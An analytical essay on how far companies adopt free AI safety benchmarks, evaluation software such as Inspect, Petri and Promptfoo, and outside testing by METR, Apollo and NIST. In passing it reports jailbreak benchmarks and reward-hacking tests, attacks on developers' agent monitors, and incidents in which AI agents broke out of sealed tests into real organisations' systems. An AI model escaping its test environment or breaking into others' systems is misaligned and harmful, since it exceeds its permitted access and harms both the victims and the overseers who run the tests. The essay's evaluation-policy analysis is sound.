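Running a public AI benchmark takes much less skill than proving a program correct, so people can less easily cite effort as their reason for not relying on one. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing?* (2024). All had used benchmarks in their work or decided against them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Most of the benchmarks they discussed measured general ability, though some measured safety.

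Hardy and colleagues used a later version of the acceptance theory, with four conditions for adoption:

- **Performance expectancy:** the user believes that the tool will do its job well enough to be useful.
- **Effort expectancy:** the user expects the tool to be easy to use.
- **Social influence:** the user thinks that people who matter want them to use it.
- **Facilitating conditions:** the user's organisation and technical systems support its use.

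The list doesn't include price. In the adoption formula, effort and support affect *h*, the burden of adopting a tool apart from its price, and social influence resembles *a*, the approval a developer gains by adopting it. Performance expectancy combines *q*, the chance that the tool works, with *B*, what the developer would gain if it did. A company could therefore report low performance expectancy for an accurate test of something its product never does.

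Public benchmarks met the last three conditions. They were generally easy to use, widely accepted and supplied with the software to run them. But people in product and policy jobs didn't think the scores gave them enough information for important decisions. One software developer had read the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, and found many of them irrelevant or wrong. A doctoral student working on medical AI found that multiple-choice scores did not predict well how models performed in a clinic. Another interviewee, who built safety tests, couldn't rely on public ones because his employer defined safety by its own policy. All three had specific reasons to doubt the benchmarks for their own uses.

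Several interviewees had responded by building their own benchmarks, which takes far more work than running a free one. This is better evidence of doubt than a complaint, because a company that is only short of time has no reason to choose the slower option. But a company may also build its own benchmark for other reasons. One engineer's company kept its test data private so that no supplier could train a model on it.

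Despite these doubts, all 19 interviewees used benchmarks to compare models, and a bad score had more influence than a good one. One described colleagues working late to fix a model whose scores had dropped before a release. Another said he had never seen anyone launch a product, or cancel a launch, because of a benchmark. Researchers needed scores to publish papers, and companies put them in their marketing. People who doubt a test may therefore use it in name only instead of refusing to use it.

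The interviews predate today's models and many of today's tests. Hardy and colleagues also recruited far fewer people who had rejected benchmarks than people who used them, and they warn that interviewees may have wanted to appear competent.

### Safety benchmarks that their makers don't use

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, on subjects including mental health, bias and toxic language. At the time of the interviews, between November 2025 and January 2026, four worked in industry and one in academia. None said they relied on published benchmarks to evaluate the safety of their own systems, although people who build benchmarks know the tests well and have little to learn before running one. Those in industry used red teaming, records of how people used the product, and users' feedback.

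Price and unfamiliarity can hardly explain this. One participant thought companies often built and publicised safety benchmarks for public relations, and that nobody knew what should follow from a good or bad score. Another had often found the tests "quite lacking" and worried that they gave developers a false sense of safety. But published benchmarks and internal evaluations serve different purposes. A company may need to know how its customers are misusing its product this month, which a fixed set of questions can't show. The benchmarks' makers still hoped outsiders would use them to compare models and hold developers to account.

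Some of the tests' weaknesses arise because the tests are public. Developers collect training data from the internet, so a model may learn the answers to a published test. One participant said that a test question is valid only until its author shares it, and he set an expected expiry date for each dataset he released. A free test can therefore lose its value as it spreads, and the funder then has to keep paying for new questions.

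That participant was the only one of the five who regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One of them had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. He had meant to keep improving it but saw little reason to without that feedback. Low use can therefore make a tool worse, which gives developers more reason to doubt it.

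Better maintenance would not resolve some disagreements about safety tests. A participant who worked on mental health found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful, so he organised training sessions and several rounds of labelling to bring their judgments closer. A second participant saw such disagreement as useful information, because stereotypes that matter in one country may not matter in another. Evidence that a test suite accurately applies its definition of harm won't persuade a company that rejects the definition.

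A sample of five people recruited through professional contacts and social media can't show how common these views are. Li and colleagues also designed the interviews mainly to learn how people keep benchmarks up to date, so they asked less about why companies adopt or ignore benchmarks. Participants brought up the lack of feedback along the way.

### Budgets and knowledge in ordinary businesses

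The best evidence that money matters comes from companies that mostly buy AI or build on it. For the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in many industries and most regions, though not in China. They asked about the main obstacles to "responsible AI" measures, a broad term that covers privacy, fairness and security as well as safety.

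| Obstacle to responsible AI measures | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Limited resources or budget | 45% | 48% |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 40% | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% |
| Resistance within the organisation | 22% | 26% |
| Lack of support from executives | 16% | 14% |

Nearly half of respondents cited resources or budget, so money sometimes matters. But a responsible AI budget covers much more than tools. Stanford HAI counts specialist staff and legal services as well as the cost of building or buying technical systems. A free evaluation suite would reduce only some of these costs, and a company with no one to run it might gain nothing. Smaller companies have less room in their budgets for such costs. Most organisations with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million on responsible AI, while 41% of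 those with at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more.

Concern about knowledge gaps may be growing partly because more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies. The share without any fell from 24% to 11% between 2024 and 2025, and companies often find out what they don't know only after they start. A "knowledge gap" can mean that an engineer doesn't know how to run a safety test, which tests exist, or whether any of them would find a fault that matters. Training would help with the first problem, but only evidence about the tests would help with the last.

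When asked what slowed progress on responsible AI, respondents had no option to say that the measures weren't worth the trouble. A separate question about obstacles to wider use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) included the option "unclear or insufficient business value", and 32% chose it. If the first question had included a similar option, some respondents who blamed budgets or internal resistance might have answered differently.

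Answers to a separate question about the effects of responsible AI policies bear more directly on whether the measures work. A quarter of respondents said their policies had reduced the number of incidents, and a fifth saw no significant effect of any kind. Only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in either year, so most had few incidents to judge their policies by.

### What the answers leave out

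The studies differ in who answered and in whether those people could easily say that a tool doesn't work.

| Study | Who answered | Could they say that the tool doesn't work? |
|---|---|---|
| Davis | 31 people in aerospace, chosen for their interest or experience | Yes, in their own words |
| Gleirscher and Marmsoler | 216 volunteers, mostly users of formal methods | Only by adding their own obstacle |
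| Garavel and colleagues | 130 leading specialists | Partly, through answers about rival methods and narrow coverage |
| Hardy and colleagues | 19 people who had used or rejected AI benchmarks | Yes, in interviews |
| Li and colleagues | Five makers of safety benchmarks | Yes, in interviews |
| Stanford HAI | Business leaders outside China | No direct answer on the list |

Doubt comes up most in the two sets of AI interviews. This may be partly because people could explain themselves at length, but Davis also let people answer freely and heard little doubt, so the difference between the tools probably matters more. Few companies get far enough with a method that takes years to learn to find out whether its results are useful, but when an engineer can run a test in an afternoon, the main question soon becomes whether the test is relevant. If this is right, making a safety tool easier to use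 will bring in more users at first, and a larger share of the remaining refusals will come from people who doubt it.

Stated reasons may also be excuses. Blaming a lack of training offends nobody and may even help a manager get a bigger budget. It is awkward to tell a toolmaker that the tool is no good, and more awkward to admit that the damage would mostly fall on other people. Companies' answers therefore probably understate the lack of private benefit as a reason for not using the tools. The specialists in the survey by Garavel and colleagues had no such reason for tact, and more than half of them said that many companies pay too little attention to quality and security. But the specialists had their own reason to blame untrained engineers, since that is more comfortable than blaming the methods.

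None of these studies set out to sample the staff of frontier developers. Some interviewees may have worked for one, but their answers can't represent the industry. Frontier developers employ skilled evaluators and have large budgets, so the two most common complaints in the business survey should apply less to them. If they still don't use a safety tool, doubt about the tool could be the reason, but so could delay, secrecy or a lack of private benefit.

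Better questions could separate these explanations. Suppose an engineer at the company with the insurance assistant tells a researcher that it stopped using the free suite because there was no time. The researcher could then ask how likely the suite was to find a serious fault that the company's own tests had missed. A very low figure would point to doubt. If the figure is high, the researcher could ask whether the company would run the suite if someone else did the work, and whether it would delay a release because of the results. A company that would do both was probably short of time. One that expects serious faults but wouldn't delay a release has too little to gain from fixing them. People are poor at predicting how they would respond to imaginary offers, so these questions would work best in a trial that gives some companies real help.

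## How far free evaluation suites are used

Public records of what developers run and publish don't depend on anyone's tact or memory, but they seldom measure use directly. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026. Only seven are in its "Popular" tier, and 137 have "stale" code repositories, the online folders where authors keep a benchmark's software and data. Neither figure counts users, so neither can establish that most free tests go unused.

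### Popular tests and stale code

A benchmark goes into the "Popular" tier if the field clearly treats it as a standard or if other researchers cite it heavily. The other 188 benchmarks are sorted into High, Medium and Low tiers by complexity, based on such things as how much reasoning they demand and whether they involve attacks on the model. The Popular tier therefore reflects a benchmark's reputation among researchers, and a company could run a Medium benchmark before every release without affecting its tier.

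Solanke gives no cut-off for "stale", which presumably means nobody has changed the repository for some time. A fixed list of questions may not need changes, and changing it would make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Developers may also run a test without using the original repository. For example, UK AISI's index of tests for Inspect includes APPS, a set of 5,000 programming problems from 2021, which volunteers and staff can run through Inspect's own packages.

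Software goes out of date. When OpenAI released version 1.0 of its Python library, for example, the update broke programs written for earlier versions. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks on jailbreaks, false statements and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each available repository, giving up if it still didn't work after four hours. Even counting the better of their two results, only 39% ran without modification, and the rest needed repairs or didn't run at all. Only 16% had flawless installation guides.

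The benchmarks with ready-to-run code gathered citations faster, while those with code that needed repairs had no such advantage. Neatly written code made no detectable difference. This suggests that the effort needed to run a test affects whether people choose it, although citations come from researchers and may not reflect what companies do. The pattern may also arise because careful researchers produce both better benchmarks and code that works.

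Broken code can also give developers a reason to doubt the results. Two teams that repair the same script differently may get different scores for the same model. But benchmarks are not unusually neglected for academic software. Chu and colleagues found that 87% of the benchmark papers had public code, against 44% of other papers on the same subjects, and that benchmark authors updated their code more often.

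### What developers report

For its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI checked which benchmarks developers had reported for seven leading models of 2025. It made one table for general capabilities and another for safety and responsible AI, each with nine benchmarks. Counting the ticks in the two tables gives these totals:

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (out of 9) | Safety and responsible AI benchmarks reported (out of 9) |
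|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Developers filled 57% of the capability cells and 8% of the safety cells. The safety list includes BBQ, a test of social bias, and HarmBench, which measures how often attacks get a model to comply with harmful requests.

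Stanford HAI cautions that the blanks don't necessarily mean developers are ignoring safety, because they run internal evaluations, red teaming and alignment tests but rarely publish the results on a common set of benchmarks. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported none of the nine capability benchmarks either, though it presumably measured what the model could do. The totals also leave out results on any safety benchmark that Stanford HAI didn't include.

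Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues avoided that last problem in *SafetyPrompts* by looking for any safety results at all in the publications that accompanied 29 leading models in July 2024.

- Thirteen reported results on at least one open safety dataset.
- Three reported results only on private datasets.
- Thirteen reported no safety results.

Of the 29 releases, 16 reported safety results, and 11 of those used the developer's own undisclosed data. Many developers were therefore testing for safety, and had paid to build their own tests when free ones were available. Together, the 29 releases used only 14 open datasets, six of them just once, although Röttger and colleagues catalogued 144. Some of the 144 came out after the models did, so developers had fewer than 144 to choose from.

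Most of the gap between capability and safety reporting could come from a difference in how much developers gain by publishing each kind of score, even if they trusted both kinds of test equally. A high coding score helps sell a model, whereas a good score for refusing to help build weapons probably wins few customers and a bad one attracts unwelcome attention. Doubt about the tests doesn't explain the gap very well, because developers report scores on capability benchmarks, which are also free, even though the people interviewed about those benchmarks had plenty of doubts.

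Safety can also be harder to measure. Stanford HAI points out that a fairness measure for a hiring tool may not suit a system that helps diagnose patients. It considers that resistance to jailbreaks applies more uniformly across systems, but developers still vary widely in whether and how they report it.

### How much doubt the tests deserve

The best evidence that developers have good reason to doubt the tests is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 81% test only for known risks, using triggers their designers chose in advance. About 68% test isolated exchanges, so an assistant could pass and still give in after a customer pressed it for ten messages. About 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, which count a rude remark and instructions for a poison as one failure each. Only 36 of the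 210 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels.

Scores with the same name may also measure different things. Solanke found that a "safety score" can measure whether a model kept a secret or be a weighted measure of its answers to medical questions. A high refusal rate is good in tests where the requests are harmful, but bad in tests where they are harmless. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counted only harmful answers. NESSiE, one of the benchmarks in the catalogue, deals with this by requiring a model both to withhold forbidden information and to provide permitted information.

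Three further problems can make a test less informative over time:

- **Saturation:** once nearly every model passes, the test can't distinguish between them. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under ordinary use. All the models tested did worse under deliberate attack, so the high ratings didn't mean that there was nothing left to find.
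- **Contamination:** a model that has trained on the questions can learn to refuse those exact requests without becoming safer in general. About 89% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use fixed data, which makes this hard to avoid.
- **Recognition:** short, plainly dangerous questions are probably among the easiest for a model to recognise as a test, which makes its answers weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

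Yu and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claiming a system is safe to deploy. They coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as indicative, but the faults are so common that moderate errors in the coding wouldn't change this conclusion.

However, a developer may only want a test to find faults. Suppose the company with the insurance assistant runs a list of 200 known jailbreaks after every update. If one that used to fail starts working again, the company has found a real fault, even though the list covers only known attacks and every result is a pass or a fail. The review gives good reason to doubt a supplier's claim that a score proves safety, but much less reason to doubt that a test could find a fault worth fixing, which is the belief that matters in the adoption formula.

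### What a release team can learn from one score

A HarmBench score provides only part of the information needed for a decision. In the benchmark's copyright tests, which check whether an attacker can get a model to reproduce protected text, GPT-4 Turbo had a failure rate of 0.6%. Yu and colleagues combine this figure with rough estimates from other sources to calculate what such failures might cost a medium-sized platform in a year.

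| Quantity | Estimate | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.6 million | 3.6 million queries |
| Share of queries that are relevant attacks | 1% | 36,000 attacks |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 0.6% | 216 failures |
| Share of failures that lead to litigation | 0.2% | 0.43 cases |
| Average damages | $31,591 | About $13,600 |

Only the 0.6% comes from HarmBench. The 1% is the share of queries in a collection of real conversations that looked like jailbreak attempts, and Yu and colleagues use it as a stand-in for attempts to extract copyrighted text. If only one in 20 of those jailbreak attempts sought copyrighted text, the annual cost would fall to about $680. For a platform with a million daily users, they estimate that the cost would be 100 to 1,000 times higher than in the table. The same HarmBench result could therefore go with either a trivial cost or a serious one.

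The score is more useful for comparing versions of a model. If the next version fails 3% of the time on the same tests, it has probably become worse, and the team should read the failed answers. Small tests can mislead even in this comparison, because a model that passes all 100 questions could still fail about 3% of similar ones. Yu and colleagues note that safety benchmarks usually give no margin of error.

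HarmBench's main result is a single attack success rate across very different kinds of harm. If it had ten categories of equal size, a model that failed 5% of the tests in every category would get the same score as one that failed half the weapons tests and passed all the others. A release team should treat these two models very differently, so it would need the results for each category.

The calculation also shows how a developer could trust a test and still have little reason to act on it. Halving the failure rate would save the platform in the table about $6,800 a year, which might not pay for a month of an engineer's time. The estimate covers only the damages the company would have to pay, and the failures that nobody sues over, about 99.8% of them, cost the company nothing.

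### Who uses Inspect

Despite these signs of neglect, some free testing tools have committed users. The best-documented are users of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Apollo Research explains in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it had run tens of thousands of test samples on the framework that Inspect replaced. It was sceptical about switching, mainly because moving its existing tests would take weeks and it would lose control over design decisions. During the trial, Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours, and sometimes added features the morning after Apollo asked for them. This helped convince Apollo that the institute would support its needs for at least a few years.

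METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute published a statement in which a METR staff member calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. In 2024, the institute said that Inspect's contributors, then just over 50, included frontier developers. The total has since passed 240. A contribution is good evidence that somebody at a company tried the software and cared enough to improve it, but it doesn't show that the company uses Inspect to decide on releases.

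An outsider could easily miss all of this. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* invites people to describe how they have used a tool, but its entry for Inspect lists no use cases.

Apollo and METR mostly test models that other companies build. Inspect has changed how they work, and their findings may influence developers, but neither Apollo's account nor the institute's includes an example of a developer delaying or changing a release because of an Inspect result. That influence also depends on whether developers accept outside testing.

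### Who uses Petri

Petri has the clearest record of routine use by a frontier developer. Anthropic uses it to assess new Claude models. Before releasing Petri, Anthropic had used similar auditing agents on Claude 4 and in a joint exercise with OpenAI. That exercise tested for whistleblowing and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The UK AI Security Institute tried an early version of Petri on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

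Anthropic's use of Petri is weak evidence that giving tools away works, because Anthropic built Petri for its own needs and didn't have to buy it. The British institute's use is better evidence, although the institute is an evaluator and not a developer. Neither shows whether Anthropic's competitors run Petri routinely. In its announcements, Anthropic doesn't name a release decision that depended on a Petri result.

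A maker that relies on its own tool has a reason to keep fixing it. For Petri's third version, Anthropic made an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model would have in a real product, so the tests are harder to recognise. According to The Decoder, Petri is based on Inspect, an earlier free tool, so Anthropic didn't have to build everything from scratch.

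### Who uses Promptfoo

Promptfoo is an open-source program that ordinary businesses use to evaluate and red-team applications built on language models. Its co-founder Ian Webster found that existing security tools didn't suit AI products while he was leading the language-model engineering team at Discord, a chat service. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that more than 125,000 developers and over 30 Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo.

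When OpenAI announced that it would buy the company behind Promptfoo, it gave a much higher figure, saying that more than 25% of the Fortune 500, or over 125 companies, trusted that company's tools. The two figures may come from different dates or count different things. OpenAI's may include paying customers, since it covers the company's "suite of tools" and the announcement mentions the open-source program separately. "Trusted by" could also mean anything from one engineer's experiment to a test that every product has to pass. Still, even the lower figure suggests that many businesses saw some value in the software.

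The purchase is further evidence of that value, although OpenAI was also buying a skilled team and its customers. In CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*, co-founder Michael D'Angelo says that Promptfoo will remain open source and keep supporting other companies' models. He wants testing to be built into how teams release AI agents. Test results would then have a real chance of changing a release, but this is still a plan, and none of these accounts describes a company holding back a product because of Promptfoo.

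Anthropic handed Petri to a nonprofit, whereas Promptfoo's new owner, OpenAI, sells models that Promptfoo's users will want to test. Competitors can inspect the open code but may worry about which features OpenAI will choose to develop.

### Why some free tools spread

All three tools let users choose what to test. The insurance company could write 20 questions about disputed claims and run them through Promptfoo or Inspect, whereas a fixed benchmark might contain nothing about insurance. The company would have to trust the software to run and score the questions properly, but it wouldn't have to rely on someone else's judgment about which questions matter. If the questions leaked or became too easy, the company could replace them and keep the software.

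Flexibility doesn't remove the need to write good questions, however. Ready-made collections help, but someone has to maintain them. According to its *Inspect Evals* page, the London nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains that collection and accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the records of the test that went wrong.

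A fixed set of questions can also become popular. In mid-2024, eight of the 29 model releases that Röttger and colleagues examined reported results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and six reported BBQ. Both tests were in at least three of the nine popular benchmark collections they studied, while 17 of the 26 open safety datasets in those collections appeared in only one. Developers may run the tests that come with software they already have, but the people who assemble collections may also choose tests that are already popular.

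The comparison between successful tools and neglected benchmarks is subject to selection bias. Inspect, Petri and Promptfoo are well known because people adopted them, and there may be equally flexible programs that nobody uses. Inspect and Petri also had prominent organisations behind them. Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks by well-known authors were cited more even though their code was no better, so reputation may explain some of the two tools' success.

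Apollo and METR mainly test models, so better testing software benefits them every day. For the insurance company, testing interrupts the work its customers pay for, so it could share Apollo's opinion of Inspect and still decide not to install it.

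## How far free red teaming and outside testing are accepted

Apollo Research and METR can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI paid no fee, because METR takes no payment for such work, according to METR's *Featured Research*. But OpenAI still had to provide the final model, a "railfree" version of it, access to the model's raw written reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR 2026).

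### What the developer gives up

The most ordinary burden of outside testing is the staff time it takes. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees, which presumably took those employees away from other work.

The developer also has to trust the tester with secrets. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels and limits who can see it, but leaks are still possible. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

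A developer can reduce the delay testing causes by giving testers less time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers say they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. A short test is less likely to find anything, so the developer partly determines how good the test is. If testers find nothing in three days, the developer has learned very little about what they could find in a month.

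Unlike the cost of a company's time and effort, the cost of publication grows with the quality of the test. Suppose the company with the hospital assistant is offered a free outside test. As before, a working test would be worth $2 million to the company and would take $150,000 of its own time and effort. But these testers publish the faults they find, and the bad publicity would cost $3 million. If the company thinks the test has a 10% chance of working, it expects to lose $250,000 by accepting. At 50%, it expects to lose $650,000, so greater confidence in the test makes the company less willing to accept it. If the testers reported only to the company, it would expect to gain $850,000 at 50%.

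A company may refuse a public test because it thinks the test will find flaws. This problem hardly arises with free software, since the company can run the test privately and keep the results to itself.

### Seven applications for NIST's pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offered outside testing to anyone who could meet its terms. Its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), began with a pilot called ARIA 0.1. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. That looks like very little interest in free testing by a respected laboratory.

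NIST tested each application by running a fixed list of prompts, having red teamers attack it, and asking field testers to use it as they might in ordinary life and then answer questions about it.

Participants in the ARIA pilot couldn't simply send in their products. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) set out three tasks: discussing a television series without revealing later episodes, planning meals for people with particular diets, and recommending travel routes. These tasks stood in for more serious risks. For example, keeping a plot twist secret is similar to withholding dangerous biological information.

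This design was reasonable for NIST, which wanted to develop better ways of measuring risk, but it was much less useful to the company with the insurance assistant. That company would have had to submit a chatbot for television, meals or travel, and would have learned little from the results about how its own product handled claims.

The June 2024 draft of the plan also required participants to sign an agreement, submit each application to all three kinds of testing, and connect it to NIST's software for recording conversations. NIST would name them in its report, but they couldn't advertise that they had taken part. In an FAQ released a month earlier, NIST (2024) said participants might be able to keep their submissions anonymous. It also asked for documents about their models, safeguards and governance. The June draft still lacked a schedule and a full description of the software connection,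 so a company couldn't have used it to estimate the work involved.

In return, participants could compare their results with others' and attend a workshop. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA is not a certification programme, so participants would not get a certificate to show customers. The approval term in the adoption formula, *a*, was therefore close to zero, whatever the participants thought of the tests.

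The count of five can't be used to calculate a refusal rate because there is no list of invited companies. NIST says it doesn't select the systems it tests and that its evaluations are open to any researcher, team or interested party. Some of the five may not have been companies. NIST had also planned far fewer tests for the pilot than for its first full evaluation, so it may not have wanted many more participants.

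Even the organisations that joined submitted only seven of the 15 applications they could have made, one per organisation for each of the three tasks. They evidently had enough confidence in the exercise to take part, so the extra work or a lack of interest in the other tasks explains the shortfall better than doubt about NIST's methods.

The testing found 49 broken rules among 267 calibrated assessments, according to the final report (NIST, 2025). But a company that learned its chatbot had revealed how a television series ends would still have to work out what that meant for its real product.

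### Who has let testers in before release

Frontier developers have accepted outside testing much more readily. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), the company said it had given the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs early access to o3. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with the government institutes, although no rule required it.

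METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

| Developer | Access reported for outside testers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and others before release; METR for internal models |
| Anthropic | US and UK institutes and METR before release; METR for internal models |
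| Google | US and UK institutes; METR for internal models |
| Meta | METR for internal models |
| xAI | Access and computing credit for METR, not necessarily before release |

It is harder to find out which companies declined, because they seldom announce that they have turned a tester away, and a company missing from METR's pilot may never have been invited. Hersey reports that civil society groups complained that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its testing commitments by releasing models in a new way, but that dispute is about whether the company did enough, not whether it refused a tester.

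Price explains almost none of this pattern. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, and donors fund METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments from them in six months of 2026. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. Companies also give METR free use of their models. In these cases the developer subsidises the tester, so a funder that made the test free would remove a cost the developer had already offered to pay.

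The tester's costs can be high, however. EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A funder that paid for them could improve the test even if the developer would have accepted a weaker one.

### Whether the results changed anything

In its 2025 account of outside testing, OpenAI sets out to explain how the tests have shaped its deployment decisions. The most concrete example concerns gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI ran experiments to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm, and it asked outsiders to review them. Their advice changed how OpenAI carried out the retraining, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. The advice thus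 played a limited part in the release decision, by changing the evidence behind it. The account includes no example of a release that OpenAI delayed or cancelled because of an outside result.

Anthropic's record is similar. METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February 2026 risk report and expected Anthropic to update the public version as the review anticipated. Outside testers have also examined the systems developers use to watch their own AI agents. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of these systems at Anthropic and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses. Both companies had good reason to value this work because it found weaknesses they could fix.

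These cases, and the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within a day, suggest that developers act on outside findings when a repair is enough. Withholding a model would require much more of them, and there is no clear public case of a developer doing so because of outside findings. There are also few public cases in which outsiders recommended stopping a release, so this doesn't show that developers ignore such advice.

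Testing just before a release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model can do harm during training or internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test.

### Control over what testers publish

OpenAI's contracts restrict what outside testers can publish. The excerpts it released in 2025 treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require assessors to submit their research for written approval before publishing it. METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol test includes a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

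In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and feared that outsiders would take trade secrets to competitors. Negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

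A company can impose these restrictions and still believe strongly in outside tests, for the reason in the hospital example. The restrictions don't prove that it does, because a leaked training method would hurt the company even if the test that leaked it were useless. The same information can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk, so a company can have an honest reason for a redaction that also protects it from criticism.

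Evaluators may also hold back criticism to keep their access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation, stood by their findings and said OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. A published report can therefore be milder than it would have been if the evaluators had a right to return.

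Employees face risks as well. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, colleagues who hear about the dismissals may tell evaluators less.

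More than 200 researchers signed an open letter in September asking for control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Safe-harbour proposals would extend similar protection to people who test a product without an invitation. The developer would promise not to sue them or close their accounts if they followed agreed rules, such as reporting a fault privately before making it public. This would let people the developer hadn't chosen test its released products, and it would require little from anyone. It wouldn't help with unreleased models, which outsiders can't reach unless the developer gives them access.

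### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

The summer's incidents gave developers new reasons both to restrict outside tests and to invite them. Anthropic's models had also broken out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into real organisations' systems, and the company halted external cyber evaluations for a time. The tests had become dangerous, so even a company that valued them highly had reason to stop until it had secured them. The pause is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic had lost faith in such tests.

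In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Six companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document that includes independent evaluation but doesn't say how it should work.

Anthropic was the first to do much of what it had promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators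 station examiners inside the largest banks. However, METR is there by invitation and lacks the legal powers that regulators have over those banks.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out many of the terms, which vary widely between evaluators.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
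|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto; METR can publicly challenge redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted |
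| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

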